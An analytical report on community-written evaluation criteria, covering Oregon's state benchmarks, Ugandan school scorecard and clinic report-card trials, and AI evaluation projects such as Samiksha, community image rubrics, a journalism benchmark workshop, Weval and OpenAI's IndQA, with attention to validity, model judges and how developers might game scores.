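Rewarding results would have been harder, because no agency controls the teenage pregnancy rate. Misaras cites a 2002 history by Leichter and Tryens, who found that the benchmarks began as a vision for the whole state and gradually became a way to hold agencies accountable. Some legislators tried and failed to apply ambitious statewide targets to individual agencies. Legislators also found that voters could blame them for missing targets that had never been realistic.

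The state later tried to connect agency measures to the benchmarks. According to the Oregon Legislature's *Performance Measures* (2004), each agency had to report annually on its own measures and on how its work influenced any benchmarks linked to them. Even so, the benchmarks never became a routine basis for decisions. A review in 2000 found that it was "not yet the norm" for cabinet and legislative leaders to study the data closely.

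In early 2007 Misaras interviewed three current and seven former legislators, two of whom had also been governor. All ten had seen at least some of the board's material. Some had used the data and others hadn't, depending partly on their committees, and several thought legislators underused it because they didn't know it well or it arrived at the wrong time. Before a vote, they wanted defensible information about that particular bill, which they often got from colleagues and lobbyists they trusted.

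Ten hand-picked interviewees can't represent a legislature. Misaras had also designed the board's new online reporting system, and the board's director sat on the committee that approved the study. If anything, those ties would bias the study towards a more favourable result, so the finding of underuse is fairly believable.

The legislature let the law that created the Oregon Progress Board lapse in 1995, then made the board permanent in 1997. Even so, the state eliminated the board's budget as of June 30, 2009, during a severe budget crisis, according to a notice from the board. There were 91 benchmarks at the time, and the website stayed up. The state's 2009 code, as reproduced by Justia, still had a section headed "Achieving Oregon benchmarks", so the benchmarks remained in law although no one was employed to update them.

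### Why this record says little about gaming

If publishing a civic indicator rarely changed a decision, officials had little reason to manipulate it. Nobody in Seattle lost a job or a contract when the salmon count fell. Most projects also took their figures from agencies that collected them for other purposes, and the volunteers who published them had no power to punish anyone. These projects therefore don't show that the residents' measures were hard to game.

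Oregon tied funding to its benchmarks, but in a way that gave agencies little reason to falsify the numbers. An agency could more easily have gamed the budget rule by describing an existing programme as serving a benchmark. That would have left the statistics unchanged, so even accurate benchmark figures wouldn't show whether agencies had gamed the rule.

Control over a result makes an indicator more useful but easier to game. Santa Monica could act on its fuel figure because it owned the vehicles. For the same reason, it could in principle have bought vehicles that run on either kind of fuel, counted them towards the target and filled them with ordinary petrol. It had no equally simple way to game the local unemployment rate.

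An AI developer's position is much more like Santa Monica's than a volunteer group's, because the developer controls how its chatbot answers. It can also work by trial and error, so it doesn't need a theory of why a score is low. Cobb's lesson about resources therefore suggests that community-written rubrics could have far more effect than civic indicators did, if developers or their customers care about the scores. But a developer that controls the answers and has reason to care about the scores also has the means and a motive to game them.

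## Randomized trials: community scorecards in schools and clinics

No city tested indicators chosen by residents against indicators chosen by officials, so the civic projects can't show whether it mattered who chose them. Researchers in Uganda made this kind of comparison in a trial in rural primary schools that ended in 2010. They assigned schools by lottery either to write their own scorecard or to use a ready-made one. The rest of the process was the same, so a large difference in results would be hard to explain except by who wrote the criteria.

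### The Ugandan school trial

A study that used unannounced visits found 19% of Ugandan primary teachers absent. Every school had a management committee that could in principle hold staff to account, but the committees often did little. Zeitlin, Bategeka and colleagues (2011), in *Management and motivation in Ugandan primary schools*, later tested whether a scorecard would help. Of the 100 schools in the trial, 30 got a standard scorecard, 30 wrote their own, and 40 were controls with no scorecard.

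The researchers designed the standard card with education officials and two aid organisations, SNV and World Vision. It covered eight themes, including teacher presence, school finances and health, with numerical indicators and a five-point satisfaction scale. The other 30 schools got the same training in how to monitor a school, but received an almost blank form and chose their own goals and measures. They picked an average of 5.75 issues each.

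In both groups, government tutors led three days of training in October 2009, and each school elected an 11-member scorecard committee. Every term the members visited the school and each filled in a card. They compared their results, first in small groups of teachers, parents or managers and then all together, until they agreed on one version and on what to improve. That version went to the district education office, and the school discussed it at the next parent-teacher meeting.

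The researchers measured the programme's effects independently of the scorecards. Examiners from the national examinations board tested pupils' literacy and numeracy before and after the programme, and survey teams made unannounced visits in November 2010 to record who was present. A committee therefore couldn't improve its school's trial results by giving the school generous marks.

| Effect compared with control schools | Standard card | Self-written card | p-value for the gap between the cards |
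|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers present | +9 points (6) | +13 points (6) | 0.51 |
| Enrolled pupils present | +5 points (5) | +9 points (5) | 0.36 |
| Test scores, in standard deviations | +0.08 (0.10) | +0.19 (0.10) | 0.34 |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. An estimate less than about two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance.

In schools that wrote their own cards, teacher absence was 13.2 percentage points lower than in the control schools and pupil absence was 8.9 points lower. (The trial's summary mislabels both figures as percentages.) Only 51% of teachers in the control schools were present, so the self-written cards seem to have removed about a quarter of teacher absences. Attendance was low partly because the visits came just before exams, when absence is common. Test scores rose by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the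 58th percentile, but this result is borderline, with a 95% range from about zero to 0.39. The standard card's effects were smaller, and none of those in the table was statistically significant.

The difference in test scores between the two cards is too uncertain to show that authorship mattered. If the cards worked equally well, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time (last column of the table). *When does community monitoring improve school performance?* (2011), a briefing from iiG, the research programme behind the trial, therefore goes too far in stating that monitoring helps "only when communities can choose the criteria".

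The gap is clearer for pupil attendance. When Zeitlin and colleagues adjusted for pupils' characteristics or included pupils who had left, the gap grew to between 8 and 10 points, with p-values from 0.03 to 0.07. So there is fairly good evidence that a self-written card is better than no card, but the evidence that it's better than an expert's card comes mostly from attendance.

The teacher attendance figures cover only teachers who were still at the school after two years, and teachers with poor attendance at the start were more likely to leave. Schools with self-written cards kept about 10 percentage points fewer of their teachers than schools with the standard card, a gap that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009). Even if all the extra teachers who left would have been absent, their leaving would explain only about 5 points of the 13-point attendance gain over the control schools. But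 it could explain the whole 4-point difference in attendance between the two cards.

Attendance is also only a proxy for teaching. In control schools, 76% of the teachers who were present were teaching when the visitors arrived. The estimate for schools with self-written cards is 9 points lower, though it's too imprecise to rule out no effect. If the attendance and teaching estimates are both right, the share of teachers who were both present and teaching rose only from about 39% to 43%.

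### Why did attendance rise when few cards tracked it?

Only 17% of the self-written cards tracked teacher absence or lateness, yet teacher attendance improved in the schools that used them. All the standard cards tracked these problems, but the committees using them reported only mild ones. Their ratings seem too favorable, because survey teams later found about four in ten teachers missing from these schools. However, the ratings came from earlier terms.

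One likely reason is that the raters were partly rating themselves. Each committee had three teachers, the head teacher and someone to represent the pupils, usually the school's guidance counsellor. Three more members represented management, such as the district education office or the church or mosque that had founded the school. Parents had only three of the 11 seats. Guloba, Kasirye and colleagues (2012), in *Community Involvement Improves Performance in Ugandan Primary Schools*, point out that teachers influenced both the ratings on the standard cards and the choice of issues on the self-written ones. Even monitors with no job at stake may hold back criticism. Cilliers (2014), summarising research on local monitoring in Ugandan schools, notes that people who care about a school's performance also have to consider morale and the difficulties teachers face.

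The most common issue on the self-written cards was housing for staff, and many also listed parents' responsibility for supporting their children's learning. Teachers may have steered the list away from themselves. Zeitlin and colleagues are more sympathetic, noting that people in remote schools usually blame absence on the lack of housing, so the committees may have been tracking its cause. The project's leaders had also encouraged the committees to be constructive instead of assigning blame. Both explanations could be true, and the trial can't separate them.

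Either way, the result doesn't fit the prediction that people neglect whatever a scorecard leaves out. But that prediction applies only when the measured tasks are rewarded, and these schools had no money at stake. Better relations with parents might also have made teachers more willing to come to work.

### Ownership and measurement quality

A scorecard written by a school's own community could improve the school in two ways. It might measure the school's problems better than an outsider's card would, which helps people see what to fix (an effect of *measurement quality*). Or writing it might make people more committed to the school and more willing to work together, even if the measures are poor (an *ownership effect*). If the improvement came entirely from ownership, a committee could write a card, never use it, and still get the benefit.

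Zeitlin and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, in which writing the card helped people coordinate. Teachers may think effort is worthwhile only if parents help with homework, and parents may help only if they expect teachers to turn up. Both can be stuck doing little until they talk and learn what the other is prepared to do.

They give two reasons for doubting that better information was the cause. First, they would expect better information to bring progress on the issues the cards raised most often, but they found no increase in spending on staff housing or classrooms. This is the stronger reason, though a year may be too short for a poor village to build a house. Second, teacher attendance improved more under the self-written cards, although the standard card measured it better. This reason is weak because the difference in attendance between the two cards could be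 due to chance.

The best evidence comes from a game that committee members played for money at the end of their training. Kabay, in *School-based Management in Ugandan Primary Schools*, explains the rules. All the players chose at the same time between two accounts:

- The personal account paid 5,000 shillings to the player who chose it.
- The school account paid 1,000 shillings to every player in the group.

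In a group of 11, each player gets 11,000 shillings if everyone chooses the school account, and 5,000 if nobody does. But a player earns 4,000 more by choosing the personal account, whatever the others do. Members who had written their own scorecard were more likely to choose the school account.

They hadn't yet used the scorecard at that point, so something about writing it, rather than any information it gave them about their school, had made them more cooperative. However, the coordination explanation doesn't quite fit the game. Parents and teachers with a coordination problem will do their part out of self-interest once they trust each other to do the same, whereas a player who chooses the school account gives up money whatever the others do. The result is therefore better evidence of goodwill or a sense of ownership than of better coordination. The game also lasted only one round, straight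 after three days of working together, and the feeling might have faded by the next term.

Another possibility is that the standard card did some harm. In slides about the trial, iiG (2011) described accountability as a "double-edged sword", because outside monitoring can weaken the motivation of people who already want to do a good job. The standard card worked less well with better-paid teachers. If it discouraged some of them, the self-written card would look better by comparison even if it created little sense of ownership.

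Researchers could have helped to settle the question by giving another group of schools a card written by a similar school nearby. These schools would have had measures chosen by people with much the same problems, but wouldn't have chosen the measures themselves. If the borrowed cards worked as well as cards that schools wrote themselves, measurement quality would be the better explanation. If they worked no better than the standard card, ownership would be the better explanation.

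### A second school study

Sarah Kabay of Innovations for Poverty Action, a research nonprofit, later studied the self-written scorecard in Mukono, a district outside the original trial. The education organisation Elevate ran the programme. In preliminary results that Kabay presented during the coronavirus pandemic, the scorecard had no effect on teacher or pupil attendance. But 6.2% of pupils dropped out of the schools that used it, compared with 9.8% in control schools, and 16% transferred, compared with 20%.

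The original trial had found no effect on dropout, so each study found an effect that the other didn't. Kabay warns that the two studies differed in important ways. One difference may be that teacher attendance was already much better in Mukono. Teachers there were present 75% of the time at the start and 88% at the end, which left less room for a scorecard to help. Some of the original gains may also have been luck.

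Only the game result appeared in both studies. Teachers in schools with the scorecard were again more likely to choose the school account. So were people who disagreed with the statement that parents often blame teachers for problems at the school. This fits the idea that the scorecard works by ending arguments about who is at fault, though cooperative people may just see less blame. Mukono had no schools with a standard scorecard, so the study there can't show whether it mattered who wrote the scorecard.

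These modest results are fairly typical of efforts to involve communities in running schools. Kabay cites a 2016 review of such programmes in low- and middle-income countries, which found 19 estimates of their effect on learning. Five were positive and statistically significant, one was negative, and 13 showed no clear effect. Zeitlin and colleagues describe an Indian trial in which researchers trained school committees to gather information about children's learning themselves, but the children learned no more than before. Training volunteers to teach remedial classes worked better, perhaps because it gave a small group a specific task.

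### The clinic trials

Clinic trials of community scorecards are better known, but the communities wrote much less of the scorecards. The most famous trial began in Uganda in 2004 and covered 50 rural health centres, according to VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?* *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2006; final version 2009) describes how a project team collected figures on the quality and quantity of care from residents and health workers and put them on report cards. Residents discussed the results, planned improvements and met the clinic staff. Child mortality fell by 1.7 percentage points.

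Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017) followed up the trial in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* and found that the improvements lasted. They also tested a cheaper version that encouraged residents to take part but gave them no information on how the staff were performing. That version had no effect on the quality of care or on health.

This suggests that ownership isn't enough. People achieved a lot when they got performance data, even though someone else had chosen it, but nothing measurable when they took part without it. The school trial doesn't contradict this, because both groups of schools had some kind of measurement. Participants may need facts to work with, even if those facts aren't ideal.

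*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports a much larger test modelled on the 2004 trial. It compared clinics with and without the programme, covering 187 health centres and 7,288 households. The research team again wrote the report cards, which showed how each clinic compared with its district average on measures such as service use and patient satisfaction. About 100 residents attended the typical community meeting and helped draw up an action plan. Clinic staff drew up their own plan, and the two sides then agreed on a joint contract.

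Twenty months later, the quality of treatment had improved slightly, by 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12), and so had patients' satisfaction, by 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12). Clinics were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs, and slightly more patients had privacy or a clear explanation of their diagnosis. Raffler and colleagues found no effect on child mortality, other health outcomes or how much people used the clinics. The sample was large enough to rule out all but very small average benefits.

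| Programme | Who wrote the measures | What the community contributed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools, standard card | Researchers, with officials and aid organisations | Ratings, targets and plans | Small effects that could be chance |
| Schools, self-written card | The school's committee | Measures, ratings, targets and plans | Better attendance, probably better test scores |
| Clinics, 2004 | The project team | Survey answers and action plans | Fewer child deaths |
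| Clinics, cheaper version | No performance measures | Participation only | No effect on care or health |
| Clinics, larger test | The research team | Survey answers, an action plan and a joint contract | Slightly better care, no effect on health |

Only the second row involves community-written criteria as defined here. In the clinics, residents decided what to do about the scores but not what they measured. That may be a sensible way to divide the work, but it means the fall in child mortality is not evidence for letting communities write criteria.

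The larger test probably found less because conditions had improved. In 2004, 117 of every 1,000 Ugandan children died before the age of five, compared with 59 in 2014. Raffler and colleagues found fewer child deaths in the areas where mortality was highest at the start. A similar programme also reduced child deaths in Sierra Leone, where mortality was even higher, but programmes in Indonesia and Tanzania had no effect on any health outcome. This pattern across a handful of countries is only suggestive, but a method that works in one decade may do little in the next.

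### Who the health workers were responding to

The clinic programmes were meant to work through pressure from residents, who would see poor results and demand better. Raffler and colleagues found no evidence of this pressure. Residents were no more likely to monitor health workers, and staff didn't feel more closely watched by them. Fewer than 20% of households in the villages had heard of the meetings.

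Residents also had no way to punish a bad health worker. When a clinic had no medicine, they couldn't easily tell whether the staff had stolen it or the government hadn't sent any. A report card shows that results are poor but not who is responsible, so the staff can always blame the government.

The improvement in care seems instead to have come from the health workers, who saw how their clinic compared with others and may have felt watched. The effect on treatment quality was nearly twice as large where local government officials came to the meetings. Unlike residents, those officials could discipline staff. But they chose which meetings to attend, and they may have preferred clinics whose staff were already keen to improve.

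### A developer outside the community

The teachers who changed their behaviour in the school trial lived and worked alongside the parents, and several had helped to write the card. If a clinic's patients write a rubric for a chatbot, the company that built the chatbot will usually have taken no part, and its engineers may never meet a patient. To them the rubric is a list somebody else wrote, much as the standard card was to the teachers who received it. The ownership effect may therefore be missing among the engineers, whose behaviour the patients need to influence.

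Patients could still benefit from working with the clinic's staff. The two groups might agree that patients will report bad answers and that a nurse will check the reports every week. Care could then improve even if the rubric measures respect poorly, so better care wouldn't show that the rubric was valid. The clinic would need an independent check of the rubric, like the survey teams' visits to the schools.

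The patients could also invite the developer to join them. It might cooperate more if it had helped choose the criteria, and it could explain which changes are feasible. But including teachers on the school committees had a drawback, since few of those committees chose to track absence. A developer might similarly prefer criteria about how patients phrase their questions to criteria about its model's mistakes. As a compromise, the developer could comment on a draft that only patients vote on, though none of these trials tested that arrangement.

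The health workers' response to their report cards is more likely to carry over to AI, because it didn't depend on their having written the cards. A company may well improve its chatbot after seeing it ranked below a competitor's, particularly if a hospital or government uses the ranking to decide what to buy. Buyers can cancel a contract, which gives them a power over the developer that Ugandan patients lacked over their clinic. The risk of losing a contract could have a much larger effect than a health worker's wish to look good at a meeting.

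The scorecard trials provide almost no evidence about gaming, because nobody's pay depended on the cards. Zeitlin and colleagues see this as an advantage, since schemes that pay teachers for results have had distorting effects. When money does depend on local reports, economists usually expect the monitor and the worker to collude to report good results. Cilliers, Kasirye and colleagues (2018), in *Pay for locally monitored performance?*, argue that bargaining between the two could instead improve both the work and the reports, and they ran a separate trial in Ugandan schools to investigate. But their argument concerns a monitor and a teacher who can bargain with each other, and patients who publish a rubric online have no such relationship with a company that can train its model on the rubric without ever contacting them.

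## Design studies: AI evaluations built with communities

Several research teams have built AI evaluations together with people who use the systems or work with those who do. Their studies record what people asked for, how much of it reached the final scoring and how the researchers checked the scores. To judge the studies fairly, we also need to know how ordinary benchmarks do on the same points. None of the teams ran a trial like the one in Ugandan schools, so their studies don't show whether community criteria lead to better chatbots.

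### How valid are ordinary benchmarks?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts read the papers and recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, how it did so and what evidence its creators gave.

| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of the 445 |
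|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78% |
| Used a definition that is widely agreed | 41% |
| Gave any evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

About 59% of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none. "Harmlessness" is one example of a contested concept, because people mean different things by it. The 53% for evidence is a lenient count, since it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The figures are also rough, because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

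Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, conclude from this review that many benchmarks are "largely useless". That goes too far, because a benchmark can be valid without published evidence. Their argument about who writes benchmarks is stronger. They cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones.

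Community evaluations can't avoid contested concepts, because communities usually want to measure respect and cultural fit. But the designers of an evaluation can state whose definition they are using and test whether the scores match it.

### Samiksha's health questions

Samiksha, the large Indian project mentioned earlier, began with a health pilot in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, a platform that pays people across India for data work, ran the pilot between June and August 2025 (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*).

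1. The researchers interviewed a representative from each of five civil society groups, four of which had already launched a chatbot.
2. They sorted the health topics that came up into themes and broadened these into eight topics, such as maternal health and care for older relatives.
3. Fifteen data workers, five for each language, wrote 810 questions on these topics. They also translated and adapted 780 questions, drawing on chatbot logs that the groups had shared.
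4. Three AI models answered about half of the questions. Data workers and two model judges rated the answers on four criteria, which the researchers had drawn from the interviews.

The questions are the pilot's best argument for community involvement, because a medical exam would cover the biology in them but probably not the rumour or the family pressure. One worker had heard from a friend that women who often wear jeans, especially at night, are less likely to have children, and asked if it was true. Another asked what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed a baby straight after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. A third had given birth by Caesarean six years earlier. Everyone was now saying it was time for another child, and she wanted a normal delivery this time.

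The questions still reflect who wrote them. All 15 workers were between 19 and 36, and 14 had studied at university level. The questions about old age therefore came from people who might look after an older relative, not from older people. The researchers' sample questions also influenced what the workers wrote. After seeing one about snake bites, several workers wrote about rat bites. After seeing one about why pregnant women shouldn't eat mango or jackfruit, a worker asked the same about papaya.

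### What happened to the groups' advice

The researchers had planned for the civil society groups to write questions with rubrics for scoring the answers. The groups supplied only a few of these and mostly talked about what they had seen in their work. They said people rarely give all the relevant information at first, so a chatbot should ask for it before answering. They also said it shouldn't confidently diagnose a disease such as blood cancer, and that if a woman's family opposes her taking a training course, it shouldn't just tell her she is free to ignore them.

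The researchers boiled this advice down to four criteria:

- *Clarity and fluency*: the language is correct and easy to understand.
- *Helpfulness and relevance*: the answer addresses the question directly and is useful.
- *Accuracy*: the information seems trustworthy and correct, judging by general knowledge.
- *Completeness and conciseness*: the answer has enough detail without being wordy.

These criteria are sensible, but an AI company could have written them without interviewing anyone. They may even penalise what the groups wanted. A chatbot that replies to a vague question by asking for the patient's age and symptoms hasn't answered directly or completely, so a rater following the criteria might mark it down. In the measurement chain described at the start, the groups explained what they meant by a good answer, but the researchers wrote the definition and left out much of that meaning.

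An example from the Collective Intelligence Project shows the same problem. A woman whose husband sometimes hits her asks a chatbot, in a mix of Hindi and English, how she can stay safe without sending him to jail. It replies in English, citing the section of the law under which she can complain. The project prefers an answer, in her mix of languages, that offers a confidential helpline, or one that explains that a protection order wouldn't send him to jail. But the project lists Samiksha's criteria as clarity, relevance, accuracy and conciseness. The legal answer could do well on most of these, because none mentions her dilemma.

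The groups also disagreed with each other. One would accept a reassuring but slightly misleading answer from a chatbot, as long as it also directed the patient to a nearby clinic. Another wanted complete and accurate answers with references. By making accuracy a criterion, the researchers in effect sided with the second group. That may well be right for a health chatbot, but it was the researchers' choice rather than the groups'. Several representatives had also warned that they could not "speak on behalf of users."

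By the definition used here, the pilot's questions were community-written but its criteria weren't. The groups had given the researchers enough material to write better criteria. A criterion such as "asks for missing information before suggesting a diagnosis" would have kept more of what the groups said and been easy for a rater to check.

### Did Samiksha's scores match people's judgements?

Besides scoring each answer, the human raters compared answers in pairs, which gave them one way to go beyond the criteria. They picked whichever answer they personally preferred, with no guidelines on what made an answer good, and recorded a spoken explanation of each choice. If they consistently preferred answers that scored badly, the researchers would know that the criteria had missed something. Hamna and colleagues report that the human ratings and preferences both favoured the same model, Qwen3.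 This is mildly reassuring, but with only three models, the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

The model judges did much worse. Their scores for individual answers had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the human ratings, so they were almost useless for predicting how a person would rate a given answer. The two judges agreed with each other more, at about 0.40. They gave nearly every answer top marks, which by itself would keep the correlation low, and they often missed errors and gaps that people noticed. Even so, the average scores from judges and people put the three models in roughly the same order. A leaderboard based on these judges might therefore be about right, but their scores would badly mislead a developer who used them to find and fix bad answers.

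The human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. Data workers judged accuracy from general knowledge, so they could still have passed a confident answer with a plausible mistake. Hamna and colleagues say that people penalised even subtle factual errors, but no doctors checked how many the raters missed, which is a serious gap for questions about dengue or tuberculosis.

The full version of *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, improved on several of these points. It evaluated 17 models in 11 languages, with over 23,000 questions on health, law, education and finance and 150,000 assessments by native speakers. The researchers consulted 14 civil society groups and held workshops to check that the rubrics matched what the groups wanted. The rubrics now cover trustworthiness and local or cultural knowledge as well as content and language quality. That is closer to what the groups in the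 pilot had asked for, although the researchers still developed the rubrics.

The Collective Intelligence Project says that domain experts and civil society partners also reviewed a representative sample of the larger project's ratings, and confirmed that the data workers understood the criteria and judged quality much as the experts did. This is the right kind of check, but the project doesn't report how often the data workers and experts agreed. That figure matters because the Collective Intelligence Project wants Samiksha's results to inform decisions about which models the Indian state buys and authorises. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* says that the results came out that December at an official Indian government event.

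### Rubrics for a cane, a drum and a boat

Johnson and colleagues got further in turning people's knowledge into criteria. They wanted to measure whether AI-generated images of six objects would seem appropriate to the people who use or value those objects.

| Community | Participants | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision people in the UK | 10 | Guide cane; braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing braille |
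| Residents of Kerala | 8 | Kasavu saree, white with a gold border; Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat |
| Residents of Tamil Nadu | 9 | Pallanguzhi, a board game; Mridangam, a drum |

In hour-long online workshops, participants looked at real photographs and AI-generated images, or heard descriptions of them, and said whether each could represent the object to the general public. They then listed the features that mattered most. The researchers turned these into rubrics of five to ten yes-or-no criteria. An image had to meet every criterion to pass, so an image of a good-looking cane with no tip would fail, though it might have scored quite well under the weighted averages that Weval uses.

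One criterion for the guide cane reads "No decorative striped patterns (candy canes)". Image models did confuse guide canes with other objects, and participants were especially bothered by images that looked like an ordinary walking stick, which is used mostly by sighted people. People from Kerala wanted images of the racing boat to show the oarsmen who stand and steer the team. People from Tamil Nadu pointed out that players tune the Mridangam with the leather straps along its body.

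The researchers also had GPT-4o write rubrics for the same objects. Comparing the two sets shows that community input added most where GPT-4o's knowledge was weakest. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree overlapped a good deal with the one from the workshops. But its rubric for the braille notetaker required a display that gives visual feedback, which would be no use to a blind person, and its Mridangam rubric left out the black circle on the drumhead that is essential to the drum's tone.

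That advantage could shrink as models learn more about such objects. But participants also contributed preferences. Braille notetakers commonly come with either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one. Participants preferred images with a braille keyboard because it shows the tactile side of blind culture and fits their campaign for more public spending on accessible technology. Training a model on more facts about notetakers wouldn't entitle it to make that choice for them. A rubric based on this preference could also reject an accurate image, so the score is better read as a measure of how blind people want to be shown than of realism.

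Unlike the Samiksha pilot, this study tested the rubrics against participants' own judgements. For over 80% of the workshop images, the rubric gave the same verdict as the majority of participants. But Johnson and colleagues had built the rubrics from those same judgements, so a good match was likely. They acknowledge this and say a proper test would need new images and new judgements.

The rubrics also leave out some of the disagreement within the communities. Participants disagreed about a third of the images, and the researchers excluded highly contested criteria, such as whether red reflective tape on a cane is acceptable. Jacksonville's volunteers had a similar rule for their indicators, with the same drawback. If most blind people don't mind red tape but a minority has a good reason to object, the rubric won't include that objection. The researchers call their approach consultation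 because participants didn't have the final say over the rubrics.

### When a model judge applied the rubrics

A rubric saves labour only if a machine can apply it. The researchers generated 50 new images of each object with five image models. GPT-4o then scored the images with the community rubrics, as did the researcher who had led the workshops on that object. I calculated the last column below from the others. It shows how often a judge that rejected every image would have agreed with the human.

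| Object | Passed by the human | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if a judge rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

Most of the images were bad, so a judge that rejected every image would have matched or beaten GPT-4o's 78% to 88% agreement for every object except the guide cane. Such a judge would be useless because it could never recognise a good image. Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure of a judge when nearly every image fails.

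The errors are clearer for individual objects. The human passed four of the 50 notetaker images, while GPT-4o passed about ten, including seven or eight that the human had rejected. GPT-4o was too strict with images of Pallanguzhi, a board game, and passed only 22% of those the human had passed. A developer who trusted these scores would think its notetaker images were much better than they were and might discard its best Pallanguzhi images.

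GPT-4o's accuracy also varied widely between criteria. It agreed with the human 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 46% of the time on whether a drumhead was made of the right material and 39% on whether braille cells were valid. Agreement was above 80% on 44% of the 48 criteria and below 50% on 10% of them. Johnson and colleagues note that many of the criteria it handled badly were highly important to participants.

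GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would probably do better. But whichever judge a community uses, it should check the results for each criterion separately. The community may then be tempted to drop the criteria that the judge gets wrong. Sustainable Seattle's task team faced a similar choice when it cut indicators for lack of data. If the blind participants dropped valid braille as a criterion because a model couldn't assess it, the scores would become more consistent, but the rubric would no longer cover something that mattered to them.

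### Journalists who wanted different things

Professionals don't necessarily find it easier to agree on criteria. In *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) observed a day-long workshop with 23 people from American journalism, 17 of whom had more than five years' experience. The participants discussed in small groups how to evaluate AI on six tasks, such as summarising and fact-checking, and six values, such as accuracy and transparency.

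Everyone valued accuracy, but how much they needed depended on the task. One participant said journalism is "not a uniform industry for bias, or accuracy". Some thought a tool used inside the newsroom could be less accurate than one whose output goes straight to readers. Accuracy could also conflict with speed, because checking an answer takes time. A good summary of a narrative story needs tension, while a summary of a factual one mainly needs to get the facts right.

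The participants also disagreed about what to make. Some wanted a standard benchmark for the whole industry, which would help newsrooms compare and choose models and put pressure on developers, though its average score might not describe any particular newsroom. Many others wanted a "cookbook" of worked examples that each newsroom could adapt to its own stories, but this would give developers no single score to respond to.

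Li and colleagues built a prototype of the cookbook with three examples of extracting information from documents or data, each based on a published investigation. One investigation used user reviews to find reports of unwanted sexual behaviour on apps in Apple's store. The reporters had classified the material by hand for their story, so the prototype can measure a model's accuracy by comparing its answers with theirs. In one example, it also checks how the model handles entries the reporters marked as "unsure".

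This is stronger evidence of validity than the other projects offer, because the reporters made these judgements for their own work and relied on them in print. But it applies only to a narrow task, and nobody has a similar answer key for whether a summary is fair. The researchers, rather than the journalists, also wrote the prototype's tests, which they designed with the workshop in mind.

The researchers also hoped to use newsrooms' internal data. Some organisations were willing to share it for research, but none would release it for a public benchmark. Participants worried that technology companies would train on anything published and use it to game the results. A newsroom that keeps its tests private can use them as held-out items, but outsiders then have to trust the scores it reports.

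### Weval's completed evaluations

Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, Weval's operators worked with Factum and grassroots civil society groups to test how well chatbots answered citizens' practical questions. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included details about the local context. A developer testing its chatbot on American elections would probably miss this problem.

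The finding is plausible, but the project's summary doesn't give the number of models or how often they failed. The scoring is also somewhat doubtful, because an AI research tool seems to have assembled the rubrics. If its information about Sri Lanka was as poor as the chatbots', the rubrics could have rewarded wrong answers. Elections are a good subject for checking the rubrics, because officials can confirm when polls open or which documents a voter needs.

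Other Weval evaluations gave outsiders different roles. The deliberation on political bias in the United States, mentioned earlier, produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, so the public had a large part in defining political bias. Twenty medical professionals reviewed the questions for an evaluation of maternal health advice in three Indian languages. Their review is some evidence that the questions make medical sense, but not that the scores are right or that mothers would have asked the same questions.

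The Collective Intelligence Project also says that Weval's evaluations influenced how companies tuned and released models, and that they gave governments independent assessments to use in procurement. It doesn't name a decision that the evaluations changed, and their use alone wouldn't show that they were valid.

### IndQA, a developer's version

AI companies also recruit local people to write evaluations. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages. The company worked with 261 experts, including journalists, linguists, a chess grandmaster and a Telugu actor and screenwriter. For each question, the experts wrote an ideal answer and weighted grading criteria, and other experts reviewed their work. A model grades answers by checking whether they meet each criterion.

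These experts wrote the criteria themselves, so in that respect they had more control than the civil society groups in Samiksha's pilot. Each criterion also applies to a particular question, and a judge can probably check whether an answer names the right festival more easily than whether it is "helpful". But the company set up the project, invited the experts and decided which of their questions to keep. The experts also aren't typical users. A prize-winning poet may write excellent questions about Malayalam literature without knowing what a farmer in Kerala asks a chatbot.

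OpenAI tested every question on its strongest models and kept only those that most of the models failed. This leaves room for scores to improve, but the scores can't show how often Indian users get a bad answer, because OpenAI removed the questions its models could already handle. The company warns that the selection may also put its models at a disadvantage against competitors' models.

The selection also makes it harder to track progress from one of the company's models to the next, which is the company's intended use. Suppose an old model and a new one each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, but their mistakes are unrelated. The company keeps the 40 questions that the old model got wrong. The old model now scores 0% and the new one about 60%, although neither is better. IndQA's real filter used several models, so the effect is probably smaller, but some of the progress on its charts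 could come from the choice of questions. A random sample of the rejected questions would have let the company measure how much.

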